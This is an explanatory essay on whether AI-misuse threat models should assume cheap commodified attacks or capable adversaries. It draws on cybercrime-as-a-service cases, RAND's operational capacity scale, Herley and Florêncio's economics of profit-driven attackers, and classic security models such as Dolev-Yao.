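# Should threat models for AI misuse assume the cheapest attack or the most capable attacker?

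## What a threat model is, and the two kinds of attack it may assume

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who attacks, what they want, and what they can do and afford. An AI developer needs one before it can call an AI model safe to release, and a government needs one to set rules for AI models. The idea comes from computer security, and much of the work on AI misuse has also started with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats cyberattacks as a possible early warning of what people will do with AI in other fields.

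The same model can be judged safe or dangerous depending on which attacker the threat model assumes. If tests show that a model writes convincing fake login pages, someone who can already rent such pages for a few hundred dollars a month gains almost nothing from it. If the model also finds unknown flaws in widely used software, a novice may not know how to make money from them, but an experienced team could use one against a well-defended company.

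Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or number of attempts that comes from using AI. Murray and colleagues divide it into efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (the attacker can launch more attacks) and target uplift (the attacker can take on larger, richer or better defended victims). Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks. A safeguard that stops a curious amateur may only delay a team that has months to look for a way around it.

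### How attacks became products

Most people who carry out cyberattacks today did not invent the attacks they use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground that leaves aside organised crime groups and states, traces how this came about. Early cybercrime was largely a small number of very disruptive attacks by committed people who prized technical skill. Larger communities of hackers formed in the 1990s as the public came onto the web. A market in tools followed, but the tools were hard to use, so a second market grew up for help in configuring them. Eventually buyers paid for services instead of tools, a model called cybercrime-as-a-service. As the tools improved, a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill could run some forms of crime.

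This history led to commodified attacks, which reuse a known technique, tool or service and so require little skill or money.

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is one example. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, from May 2024, describes prosecutors' allegations about the LockBit group. Its developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, arranged for the design of the code, ran the servers and recruited "affiliates" to carry out the attacks. Affiliates worked from an online control panel and kept 80% of each ransom, and Khoroshev typically took the other 20%. Together they attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million. In the indictment, the department compares the developers to a software company marketing its product.

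Paid denial-of-service is cheaper and simpler. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or server with traffic until it stops responding. In 2025 Polish authorities arrested four people aged 19 to 22 on suspicion of running six platforms that sold such attacks for as little as 10 euros, according to Antoniuk, in *Poland arrests four in global DDoS-for-hire takedown*. The customer names a target and pays, and the operators carry out the attack from rented machines. Far more people use these services than run them. When authorities in 21 countries acted against the services in April 2026, they gained access to databases with over 3 million criminal user accounts, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* counts "more than 11" defendants charged in Anchorage and Los Angeles over four years for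 facilitating such services. Even if some users hold several accounts, they still far outnumber those defendants.

Criminals can buy kits for phishing, which tricks people into handing over their login details. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes one called Tycoon 2FA, whose alleged main developer, Saad Fridi, worked with partners who handled marketing, payments and technical support. Thousands of criminals used it, and by mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026) puts the price at $350 a month, while Cloudflare (2026) gives a starting price of roughly $120. Cloudflare also notes a widespread belief that the kit's makers adapted it from an earlier one called Dadsec. Companies and police took down Tycoon 2FA's infrastructure on 4 March 2026, but CrowdStrike's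 *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the security company still handled at least 30 suspected Tycoon incidents from 4 to 6 March.

However, two earlier studies reviewed in *Entanglement* (2022) found few advertisements for attack services, despite clear evidence that cybercriminals specialise. One study covered eight anonymous online markets over six years, and the other covered a well-known hacking forum over eleven. Perhaps the critical parts of a crime are hard to outsource, in which case a criminal without skills would still be unable to carry out those parts. Alternatively, many of the tasks may need only ordinary computing skills and no secrecy, so criminals hire for them elsewhere.

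### Attacks built for one victim

A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, describe the extreme case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how thieves might steal the files that make up a trained AI model. In the most ambitious state operations, which even the most advanced states run infrequently, dedicated teams tailor their research and methods to one organisation. The RAND researchers cite a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. By contrast, Vac Stresser and Mythical Stress, two of the paid denial-of-service sites that US authorities seized in April 2026, each advertised tens of thousands of attacks per day.

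Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, similarly distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost is almost independent of the number of users attacked. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, also by Herley, expresses the distinction in terms of the total cost of attacking N users. Doubling N raises the cost of a scalable attack, such as phishing by mass email, very little, while the cost of every other attack is proportional to N.

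A commodified attack is one its user did not have to invent, but it isn't necessarily scalable, because the user may still have to work on each victim in turn. Tycoon's subscribers rented a kit that let them send the same message to thousands of people at little extra cost, which made the first stage of their attack scalable. The next stage was targeted. Cloudflare found that once attackers were inside a company's email, they would often read the correspondence, learn how the company paid its bills and send a false invoice from the real account.

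### What "the typical attacker" can mean

People who want threat models to be realistic often appeal to the typical attacker. They may mean the most common attacker, the one who uses the cheapest method that works, or the one who causes most of the loss, and these may be different attackers.

Customers of paid services make more of the recorded attack attempts than highly capable attackers do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, from May 2025, attributes hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks to nine sites. Such counts miss many attacks by the most capable attackers. The RAND researchers write that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told them that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks the experts knew of had never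 become public. Amateurs would probably still lead the count if all of those attacks came to light, but nobody can determine the true number of state operations from public records.

The cheapest method that works depends on the victim at least as much as on the attacker. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate ways to steal an AI company's research secrets, for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts judged several routes feasible for every type of attacker, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and the manipulation of staff. These routes work mainly because of the defender's mistakes, and a state can use them as easily as an amateur can, so a cheap method is poor evidence of a weak attacker.

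Ranking attackers by the loss they cause gives yet another order. LockBit had about 2,500 victims, a small number compared with hundreds of thousands of denial-of-service attempts, but US prosecutors put the wider damage from LockBit, such as lost revenue and recovery costs, at billions of dollars. The ranking also depends on which harms are counted. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, but note that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. The term "typical attacker" is clearest when it means the kind of attacker who makes the most attempts, leaving open which kind causes the most harm.

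An attacker's skill is also hard to infer from an attack, because a tool can be far more sophisticated than the person using it. The phishing kit Tycoon 2FA defeated multifactor authentication, the second check (a code sent to a phone, for example) that many organisations rely on to stop password thieves. Microsoft says it let criminals with limited expertise run sophisticated campaigns. The developer supplied the skill, and subscribers used an attack recipe, a ready-made method that someone can follow without being able to invent it. An attacker can also be more capable than their tool suggests. Microsoft reports that services like RaccoonO365, another phishing kit, serve everyone from opportunists after quick cash to state actors with political aims.

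A threat model's description of an "unskilled" attacker also needs to include which tools that attacker can get. Money is not always enough to get them. Tycoon's operator, for example, refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from a trusted intermediary.

### Grading operations and dividing attacks into stages

Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed a common vocabulary for how much an attacker can do, a scale of operational capacity with five levels from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale in full. Each level describes an operation roughly as capable as the effort in its row, or less capable.

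| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
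| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
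| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The levels grade operations, and the same group may run operations at several levels. A skilled hacker who sends the same crude attack to everyone is running an OC1 operation. Murray and colleagues also need to describe attackers, so they define an OC3 actor as one who would perform operations of at most OC3 level. The experts whom the RAND researchers consulted agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 operations can achieve than about what OC4 and OC5 operations can.

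Brass-Gershovich and colleagues work out what it would take to protect a secret against an adversary at a given level of the scale, but they leave each organisation to decide which level it has to worry about.

A second vocabulary divides an attack into stages. The defence company Lockheed Martin calls the sequence a "kill chain". MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It lists 14 tactics, meaning things an attacker may need to achieve, such as gaining initial access, moving from one machine to others, or getting stolen data out. Each tactic includes techniques, which are specific methods of achieving it. Real attacks seldom follow the list from top to bottom, because an attacker can skip some tactics, change their order and repeat them.

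Stages matter because AI may help with some and not with others. In the models that Murray and colleagues build, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. An attack might have six steps, five of which work 90% of the time and one only 10%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. AI that makes one of the easy steps certain would raise this to less than 7%, while AI that improves the hard step from 10% to 50% would raise it to almost 30%.

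The hard step in this example is a bottleneck, the stage of an attack that costs the most or fails most often and so limits how many attacks happen. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes that people who test AI models concentrate on bottlenecks. To find them, it uses detailed records of past breaches from the security company Mandiant and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. The bottleneck depends on the attacker. For example, someone who rents a phishing kit has paid to get past stages they could not complete alone.

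Researchers give three answers about whom an assessment should guard against. Some would model the attacker's real constraints, since an attacker who wants money must find viable targets, meaning victims against whom an attack would succeed and earn more than it costs. Others would assume a capable adversary, an attacker with skill, resources and persistence who adapts to defences and will find any remaining weakness. A third group, including Murray and colleagues, would model several attackers, from amateur phishers to state spies, and weigh the expected harm from each.

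## The case for modelling attackers as constrained by cost

Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, both Microsoft researchers, argued in detail for modelling the attacker's real constraints in papers published from 2010 to 2014. They began by asking why few of the roughly two billion people then using the internet came to harm in any one year, even though most of them ignored most security advice.

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) cites a survey by the security company Webroot in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, 41% shared passwords with others, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Another study found that even among system administrators, fewer than 40% had installed a long-available fix against Slapper, a malicious program that spreads by itself. But estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each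 year below 5%. Five per cent of two billion users would still be 100 million people, but the puzzle was how the other 95% escaped when most of them had the kinds of weakness that security experts warn about.

### Why most users cannot face a determined attacker

In the traditional threat model, an attacker called Mallory has a list of possible attacks on a user called Alice and tries them until one works. Alice is safe only if she blocks every attack on the list. One popular textbook calls this the principle of easiest penetration and tells defenders to expect an intruder to use any available means.

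Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that there are too few attackers for each of two billion users to have one who studies them and persists until something works. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, there would be 1,000 users for each of them. Some people and organisations do have a personal attacker, but a threat model that fits them cannot fit everybody.

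How many people determined attackers can target depends on the effort each victim takes, as well as on the ratio. A criminal targeting 1,000 users in a year would have to attack about three a day, which is easy if each takes a few minutes and impossible if each takes a month. The rest of Herley's argument is about that effort.

Herley also objects that the traditional model makes trade-offs impossible. If Alice fails unless she blocks every attack, blocking nine out of ten is worth no more than blocking none. She has no reason to worry more about malicious software that records her typing than about a stranger reading her screen over her shoulder. And because new attacks keep appearing, she can never block them all. Herley accepts that hardly anyone believes this literally, and the same textbook also advises people to protect things in proportion to their value. But Alice can't use that advice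 to work out which attacks she can safely ignore, and Herley wanted a rule that would let her do so.

### The profit condition

An attacker who wants money has to choose a victim, gain access to something, and turn that access into money. The attack is worth repeating only if

E{G} > C

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost. The average includes every failed attempt, and the cost includes the work of finding victims and of getting money out at the end. An attack may therefore work perfectly against some people and still lose money overall.

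In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calculates when attacking everyone is profitable. Suppose a fraction d of the population are viable targets, each success brings a net gain of G, and each failure costs C. Attacking everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1 person in 100 is viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

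If attacks cost nothing, the condition rules out no attacks, and Alice must again block them all. Herley gives several reasons to think that costs are never quite zero. If spam were free, it would overwhelm all other internet traffic. A script that finds dozens of victims in a day still needs equipment to run on, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to find dozens more every day. Somebody also has to turn the stolen access into cash.

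### Scalable attacks and targeted attacks

In Herley's notation, where C(N) is the total cost of attacking N users, a scalable attack is one for which

C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

where ≪ means "much less than". People see scalable attacks every day, but Herley points out that few types of attack qualify, because a single step that takes human effort for each victim is enough to rule one out. Spying on a screen means getting near it, and guessing a password from the name of someone's dog means finding out about the dog. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous. Anyone who sends a message to millions of people alerts defenders and shows other criminals what works.

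*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares mass and targeted attacks using a real spam campaign, which sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim, with that time valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 emails in the spam campaign.

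To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make up that factor of 900,000 by succeeding more often, taking more from each victim, or both. Herley doubts that a higher success rate would be enough. In one experiment, personalised phishing messages fooled 72% of people, only 4.5 times the 16% fooled by generic ones. However, real spam does far worse than 16%. Herley reports that one campaign advertising drugs had about 8 successes per 100 million emails. A targeted attacker who succeeded one time in ten would have a success rate more than a million times higher.

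Herley's argument from competition is stronger. Mass attackers flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, so the value of each one falls, while the targeted attacker still has to put in an hour's work per victim. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough that fewer than 2% of people in the US have more than the average. But that makes the other 98% unpromising targets, which would explain why targeted attackers leave most people alone.

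Personalised messages could help a mass attacker too, if they cost almost nothing. On the spam campaign's figures, a 4.5-fold improvement would be worth only two or three thousandths of a cent per email, which is too little to pay a person to personalise it. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) note in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that AI may have changed this.

### Getting the money out

Stealing a bank password is much easier than stealing money with it, according to Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund everything. If customers could easily make transfers that nobody could trace or reverse, any of them could send their own money to a secret account, report a theft and demand a refund. Banks could not afford to promise refunds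 if that were possible, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

Thieves get round this with money mules, people who accept a transfer into their own account and send the money on by an irreversible method. Mules often believe they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has then lost nothing, and the mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained.

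A mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, so thieves need a steady supply. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) concludes that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules, not stealing passwords. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Researchers who spent ten days examining Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen banking passwords. At that rate, if each mule handled one transfer, thieves would need about 300,000 mules a year to use this one network's passwords.

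There is good evidence that banks can reverse transfers. In five thefts that the journalist Brian Krebs documented, thieves took about $5 million and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it, leaving the thieves with about $1 million. Florêncio and Herley also point out that sellers offered stolen credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. If emptying an account were easy, sellers would do it themselves. But Florêncio and Herley also warn that nobody had reported seeing a completed sale on these markets and that cheating was common, so prices might be low only because buyers expected fakes.

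Ransomware has since weakened this part of the argument. Criminals still need a way to get paid, as Herley argued, but ransomware victims make the payment themselves, so there is no unauthorised transfer for a bank to reverse. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that worked best against people without good backups, and judged bank passwords to be the best thing a criminal could steal from consumers, "though that best is not very good". LockBit alone later collected at least $500 million, mostly from organisations rather than the consumers Herley had in mind.

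### Finding the few viable targets

A targeted attacker needs a way to tell viable targets from everyone else before spending money on them. Attackers can estimate how likely a person is to be viable from signs such as their address or occupation. But when viable targets are rare, most people who show these signs may not be viable, just as most people who test positive for a rare disease may be healthy.

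Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs 1 success in 20 attempts to make a profit. A population of one million then contains 100 viable targets and 999,900 other people. If the attacker chooses whom to attack by a sign that all 100 viable targets show, at most 1,900 of the others can show it too, because 100 successes in 2,000 attempts is 1 in 20. That is 0.19% of the others, so the sign must be at least about 526 times more common among viable targets.

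Herley gets nearly the same answer with a shortcut. Let R be the number of times commoner the signs are among viable targets than among everyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(viable, given the signs) = dR / (dR + 1 − d)

When d and dR are both much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1, so the probability is roughly dR. If the attacker needs a success rate of T, dR must be at least T, so R must be at least T/d. In the example, T/d is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500.

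The shortcut fails when dR is not small, which affects one of Herley's illustrations. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes signs that give an attacker a 90% chance of finding a viable target when 1 person in 100 is viable, and states that the same signs give only a 0.09% chance when 1 person in 100,000 is viable. That figure is 90% divided by 1,000, the factor by which viable people have become rarer.

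But the division is valid only if the shortcut holds at both densities. When 1 person in 100 is viable, the odds that a random person is viable are 1 to 99. To raise these to the 9-to-1 odds that a 90% chance represents, the signs must be 9 × 99 = 891 times commoner among viable people. This makes dR equal to 8.91, and the shortcut would treat that number as a probability, which can never be more than 1. With the same signs and a density of 1 in 100,000, the exact rule gives

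891 / (891 + 99,999) ≈ 0.88%

The attacker would therefore succeed about once in 113 attempts, roughly ten times the success rate Herley gives. Herley's general point still holds, because signs that were right nine times out of ten at the higher density are wrong more than 99% of the time at the lower one.

### Why attackers pass over most viable targets

An attacker who is stricter about whom to attack can waste fewer attempts but will miss more of the viable targets. The true-positive rate is the share of viable targets the attacker pursues, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else the attacker pursues by mistake. To succeed often enough, the attacker needs a true-positive rate at least about T/d times the false-positive rate.

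That is often very demanding. Herley calculates that the ratio is about 14.5 for mammograms and 7.8 for decisions to remove an appendix, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from. An attacker who needs 1 success in 10 attempts, when only 1 person in 100,000 is viable, needs a ratio of 10,000. In Herley's example, attackers can reach this only by attacking under 1% of the viable people. The rest would be profitable victims, but the attacker cannot distinguish them from everyone else cheaply enough.

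The Nigerian scam paper shows how quickly this problem grows as viable targets become rarer. In one of its examples, an attacker given one random viable target and one random non-viable one picks the viable one 95% of the time. A successful attack nets 20 times the cost of an attempt. The last two columns below apply Herley's percentages to a population of 100 million.

| Density of viable targets | Share of viable targets attacked | Viable people | Viable people attacked |
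|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68.3% | 1,000,000 | 683,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.1% | 100,000 | 30,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% | 10,000 | 650 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.61% | 1,000 | 6 |

From the top row to the bottom, viable attackers become 1,000 times rarer, but the number of victims falls by a factor of more than 100,000.

These percentages come from a mathematical model, not from records of what attackers do, such as which software flaws they exploit. They also depend heavily on how accurately the attacker can judge targets. When a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt and 1 person in 100,000 is viable, an attacker who judges correctly 95% of the time goes after about 3.5% of viable targets, while one who judges correctly 99% of the time goes after 32%. Herley replies that such accuracy is hard to get when viable targets are rare. An attacker might need hundreds of known victims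 to learn how to recognize viable targets, but couldn't find that many without already being able to recognize them.

Attackers with little money also struggle to use strategies that are profitable on average but can fail many times before they succeed. Herley describes an attack that costs $20 an attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, with a gain large enough to make it worthwhile on average. Someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim, so they have to stick to safer prospects. States and rich criminal groups, the attackers defenders fear most, can afford to keep trying, so this constraint matters most for amateurs.

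### Why mass attackers face average defences

Mass attackers don't have to choose targets, but by attacking everyone they get only the average result. Florêncio and Herley write the expected profit of a mass attacker as

U = (1 − S) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

Here p₁ is the chance that the first user falls for the attack, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and so on for all n users. S is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. Each user who takes more care reduces the total. If enough people are careful, the attack loses money and nobody runs it, which also protects careless users.

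By contrast, an attacker who targets one particular person picks the method with the best chance of success against that person relative to its cost. In that case, the person's weakest point matters a great deal and the traditional threat model is correct.

Florêncio and Herley illustrate the difference with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account per million people attacked. An attack this simple would also attract competitors. If 100 criminals try it, they reach the same few accounts and share the money, so the average gain falls by another factor of 100. Herley's *Small World* (2013) shows that such collisions always reduce attackers' total earnings, and that the loss gets worse as victims become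 rarer.

The percentages in the dog's-name example are made up, and the conclusion depends on attackers having to exploit each bad habit separately. Few people use a dog's name, but many use a pet, a relative, a football team or a birthday. An attacker who could check for all of these in one automated pass would have a much larger pool of victims. By Herley's own figures in the Nigerian scam paper, dividing one vulnerable population into 20 groups that each need a different attack cuts the share of viable people attacked from 34% to about 2%. A tool that let attackers treat the 20 groups as one would undo that protection.

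### Why some scams are deliberately implausible

The cost of false positives may also explain why scammers who offer a stranger a share of a fortune in return for help, and then ask for money, so often say the fortune comes from Nigeria. On a website that catalogues these emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so a sender who wanted as many replies as possible would surely name a different country.

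Herley argues that the sender wants replies mainly from the most gullible people, because they are the most likely to pay. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence that someone has to conduct by hand, so people who reply and later become suspicious are expensive false positives. An absurd story puts these people off before they reply.

Suppose a scammer spends $20 corresponding with each person who replies, and each victim who pays sends $2,000. A plausible email that gets 10,000 replies and 20 payments costs $200,000 to follow up and brings in $40,000, a loss of $160,000. An absurd one that gets only 200 replies and 10 payments costs $4,000 and brings in $20,000, a profit of $16,000.

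Herley inferred this from the wording of the emails, without access to scammers' accounts or a comparison of two versions of a message. Scammers may copy emails that have worked without understanding why. The result would be the same, because they would copy the emails that made money.

### Which attacks and attackers the argument covers

Herley uses these constraints to decide which attacks people can ignore. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks. People can best ignore targeted attacks that have few viable victims, that don't let the attacker identify those victims, or that are hard to turn into money. One example is spying on screens and keyboards from nearby, for which Herley guesses that perhaps 1 device in 100,000 would be worth the effort.

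Defenders can also make attacks less profitable. A small charge on every email would make the cost of spam proportional to the number of recipients. Banks could create fake accounts that waste the time of anyone who breaks into them. Because attackers are so sensitive to the density of viable targets, a modest number of fakes might help a lot.

Someone assessing an AI model this way would ask whether it lowers a cost that currently makes an attack unprofitable. A thief who cannot find money mules would gain little from help with stealing passwords, but a model that helped attackers recognise viable targets could be very valuable to them even if it offered no new technique.

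Herley admits that such judgements will sometimes be wrong and that defenders have to correct them as evidence comes in. If criminals are clearly profiting from a type of attack or victim, such as small US businesses, extra protection is justified whatever the theory predicted.

The argument also covers only attackers who want money. Herley accepts that the traditional threat model suits high-assurance settings, where defenders try to block every attack. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* excludes attackers who know their victim, who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, or who value the victim's assets above their economic worth. It also excludes advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced groups that infiltrate a chosen organisation and stay there. Their paper on password-stealing deals only with US consumers' bank accounts.

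These exclusions matter because several of the constraints disappear when money is not the goal. A spy who wants a document succeeds by copying it and does not need a money mule. Someone with a grudge already knows whom to attack. The attacker's gain is also a poor guide to the victim's loss in such cases, since a vandal can destroy something valuable without earning anything.

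## The case for assuming a capable, motivated adversary

Defenders often cannot tell in advance whether they will face a spy, a vandal or someone with a grudge, so security engineers have usually assumed a skilled, patient attacker who will try anything that might work. This assumption is older than computers, and its earliest versions had more careful limits than the slogans that came later.

### Where the assumption comes from

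In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a reliable military cipher. The most famous, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and devices that users have to carry. Only the key, which users can memorise and change, has to stay secret.

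Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. He wrote that nobody needed to invent phantoms or suspect clerks of taking bribes. If enough people carry a code book, the army may lose it in any battle that one of them fights, so an enemy can get it by winning a skirmish, without being brilliant. Kerckhoffs also accepted that no such cipher could be mathematically unbreakable, and asked only that it be unbreakable in practice.

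Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to solve, because orders in the field matter for only that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can immediately read every other message that uses it.

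A century later, *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defined the capable attacker mathematically. The paper studies public-key encryption, in which a public directory lets anyone encrypt a message for a given user, but only that user can decrypt it. The attacker, called the "saboteur", can obtain, alter or replay any message that crosses the network. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with others and receive messages from them, but cannot break the encryption or tamper with the directory.

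In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and sends it with her name attached. Bob confirms receipt by decrypting the secret, encrypting it for Alice and sending it back. Someone who only listens can't learn the secret. But a saboteur can intercept Alice's message, replace her name with their own and forward it to Bob, who then sends the secret back encrypted for the saboteur. Dolev and Yao prove that the protocol is secure if Alice and Bob each put their own name inside the encrypted text.

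For protocols that use only layers of encryption and decryption, they found a simple test. A protocol is secure if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Messages between two users always carry at least one layer of encryption belonging to one of them.
- Nobody, when composing a reply, applies their own D without also applying their own E.

Bob's reply fails the test because he applies his own D and then only Alice's E. A designer who uses this test need not guess what an attacker will try, because a protocol that passes is safe against every sequence of moves the saboteur could make. Dolev and Yao call their definition of security conservative because some of these moves would work only if a user started the right conversation, which might never happen. O'Reilly's *The Dolev-Yao model*, an extract from a textbook on security protocols, describes their intruder as the basic model in virtually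 all later work.

The principle of easiest penetration, which Herley criticised, comes from Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing*. The relevant chapter, available on InformIT as *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, gives the example of a burglar who will not attack a thick metal door if a window is easier. The Pfleegers add that the intruder may not choose the most obvious route or the best-defended one.

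The principle predicts that attackers will take the cheapest route, and Herley agrees. He and the Pfleegers disagree about which other routes a defender may leave open. Herley would leave open those that cost an attacker more than they bring in. The Pfleegers want specialists to consider every route, and reconsider them whenever the system changes, because strengthening one part may make another more attractive.

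They also distrust predictions about what attackers will bother to do. In one of their stories, researchers reported a flaw in a wireless security system to its chief designer, who replied "that would work, but no attacker would try it". In another, from the Pfleegers' longer version of the chapter, car engineers saw no need to protect the software in their vehicles because they thought it was too complicated for hackers to understand and wouldn't interest them. But vehicle owners have always liked to tinker, even when there is no money in it, and there were already reports of people recalibrating the speedometers of two Japanese motorcycles so that they could go faster than the law allowed.

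Hoepman objects in *weakest link fallacy* that a properly designed system does not fail when its weakest part does. Hoepman compares security to a wall that people shoot at. Sometimes one hole is big enough to crawl through, but more often the attacker needs several. The principle of easiest penetration is therefore most convincing when an attacker can choose between routes, such as a door and a window. When the attacker must get past several barriers in turn, finding one weak barrier may not be enough.

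### Attackers who are blocked can move to another method

Records of attacks show what works against current defences. Most burglars in a town might climb through windows, but they would not necessarily give up if everybody fitted window locks.

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modeled this idea in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). An attacker repeatedly uses the cheapest open route. The defender is not certain which route that is, but learns from each attack and can then block the route. The attacker then moves to the next cheapest, until no profitable route is left.

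Suppose a successful attack earns $100 and the four routes to it cost $10, $30, $60 and $200. At first, every attack on record uses the $10 route. When the defender blocks it, attackers switch to the $30 route, and later to the $60 one. Once that is blocked too, they stop, because the $200 route would lose money. The defender could not have learned from the early records that the second and third routes were worth blocking. Blocking helps even before the attacks stop, since the attacker's profit falls from $90 to $70 and then to $40, and some attackers may leave for more profitable work.

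Card fraud in the UK followed a similar pattern. British shops used to check a customer's signature, which a thief could forge. Banks then issued cards with chips, and by February 2006 shops expected customers to enter a PIN instead. The banks' payments association, APACS, published these annual losses:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £114 million | £69 million | £54 million |
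| Cards stolen in the post | £73 million | £15 million | £10 million |
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £99 million | £170 million |
| Purchases made without the card, such as online | £151 million | £213 million | £328 million |
| All card fraud, including other types | £505 million | £427 million | £610 million |

Losses from lost cards and cards stolen in the post, which PINs were meant to prevent, fell by about two-thirds. But fraud committed without the card more than doubled. Counterfeiting fell, then recovered, because the new cards still had magnetic stripes that criminals could copy and use in countries that did not yet check chips. By 2008 total losses were about a fifth higher than in 2004.

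Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of this increase would probably have happened even if criminals had not changed methods. The totals also do not show whether the same people were responsible, and losses later fell, to about £440 million in 2009. Still, anyone who had used the 2004 figures to decide which kinds of fraud to ignore would have made a serious mistake about remote purchases.

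Other attackers change methods much more slowly. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, found that repeat attacks on a computer became more likely to exploit a new software flaw than the old one only after more than two years. They argue that mass attackers have little reason to pay for a new method while enough people remain vulnerable to the old one. If so, a long period without new methods may show only that defenders have not yet forced attackers to look for them.

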